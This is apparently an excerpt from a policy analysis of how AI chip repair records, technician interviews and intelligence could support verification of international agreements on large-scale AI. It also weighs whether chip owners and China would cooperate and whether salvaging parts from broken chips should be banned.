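*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" of checks on compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, one with network taps and the other with sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff who are interviewed, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if complete, should be able to detect a violation by itself, including a hidden cluster of thousands of chips.

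Repair information does not make a seventh layer, but it could strengthen several of the six.

| Information | Where it fits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair logs and return requests | Chain-of-custody checks, which support the two outside-device layers | Chips missing from the registry |
| Technicians who report a violation | Whistleblowers | Fear of punishment |
| Questions to technicians | Interviews | Coordinated lies |
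| Covert monitoring of workshops and parts dealers | National intelligence | Other states cannot easily check the findings |
| Advertisements, tenders and suppliers' documents | Supplementary evidence | Easy to avoid leaving |

Chain-of-custody checks follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips already in use would be a challenge, though inspectors might trace many of them retroactively. Repair logs would help with these chips by providing a confirmed location years after the sale.

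### Would owners and Beijing cooperate?

Owners hiding chips from inspectors could avoid monitored repair firms. A small company would struggle to do so because it lacks the skills and donor parts, but a government could set up its own workshop. A secret cluster of 5,000 H100s with an annual failure rate of 9 per cent would produce about 450 faults a year, or fewer than 40 a month. The second Shenzhen firm says it can handle 200 chips a month, so a small team could do the repairs.

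Monitoring repair firms is therefore much better at finding private stocks than at exposing a state project. It would still make such a project harder to run, because the government would need skilled technicians and a discreet supply of parts, and each additional person might talk. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that avoiding one kind of detection at a secret data centre can create risks of another, though they caution that a small, carefully vetted group is less likely to leak.

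Beijing's reluctance is the more serious obstacle. The repair firms keep scarce computing power running, and exposing them would give Washington evidence of smuggling and a list of businesses to punish. China would probably want a binding US promise not to use the data to enforce export controls. It could also demand equal access to American repair records, including returns to Nvidia and Supermicro. Unless an agreement is important enough to justify these concessions, outsiders will have to rely on public information and intelligence.

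The draft agreement would ban salvaging parts from broken chips unless its technical body gave permission. A strict ban would stop some repairs and shrink the stock of undeclared chips faster, but it would also drive workshops that depend on salvaged modules into hiding. Inspectors might then mistake a fall in visible repairs for a fall in the number of chips. If registered firms could salvage parts as long as they logged both the donor chip and the repaired one, more of the work would stay where inspectors can count it.
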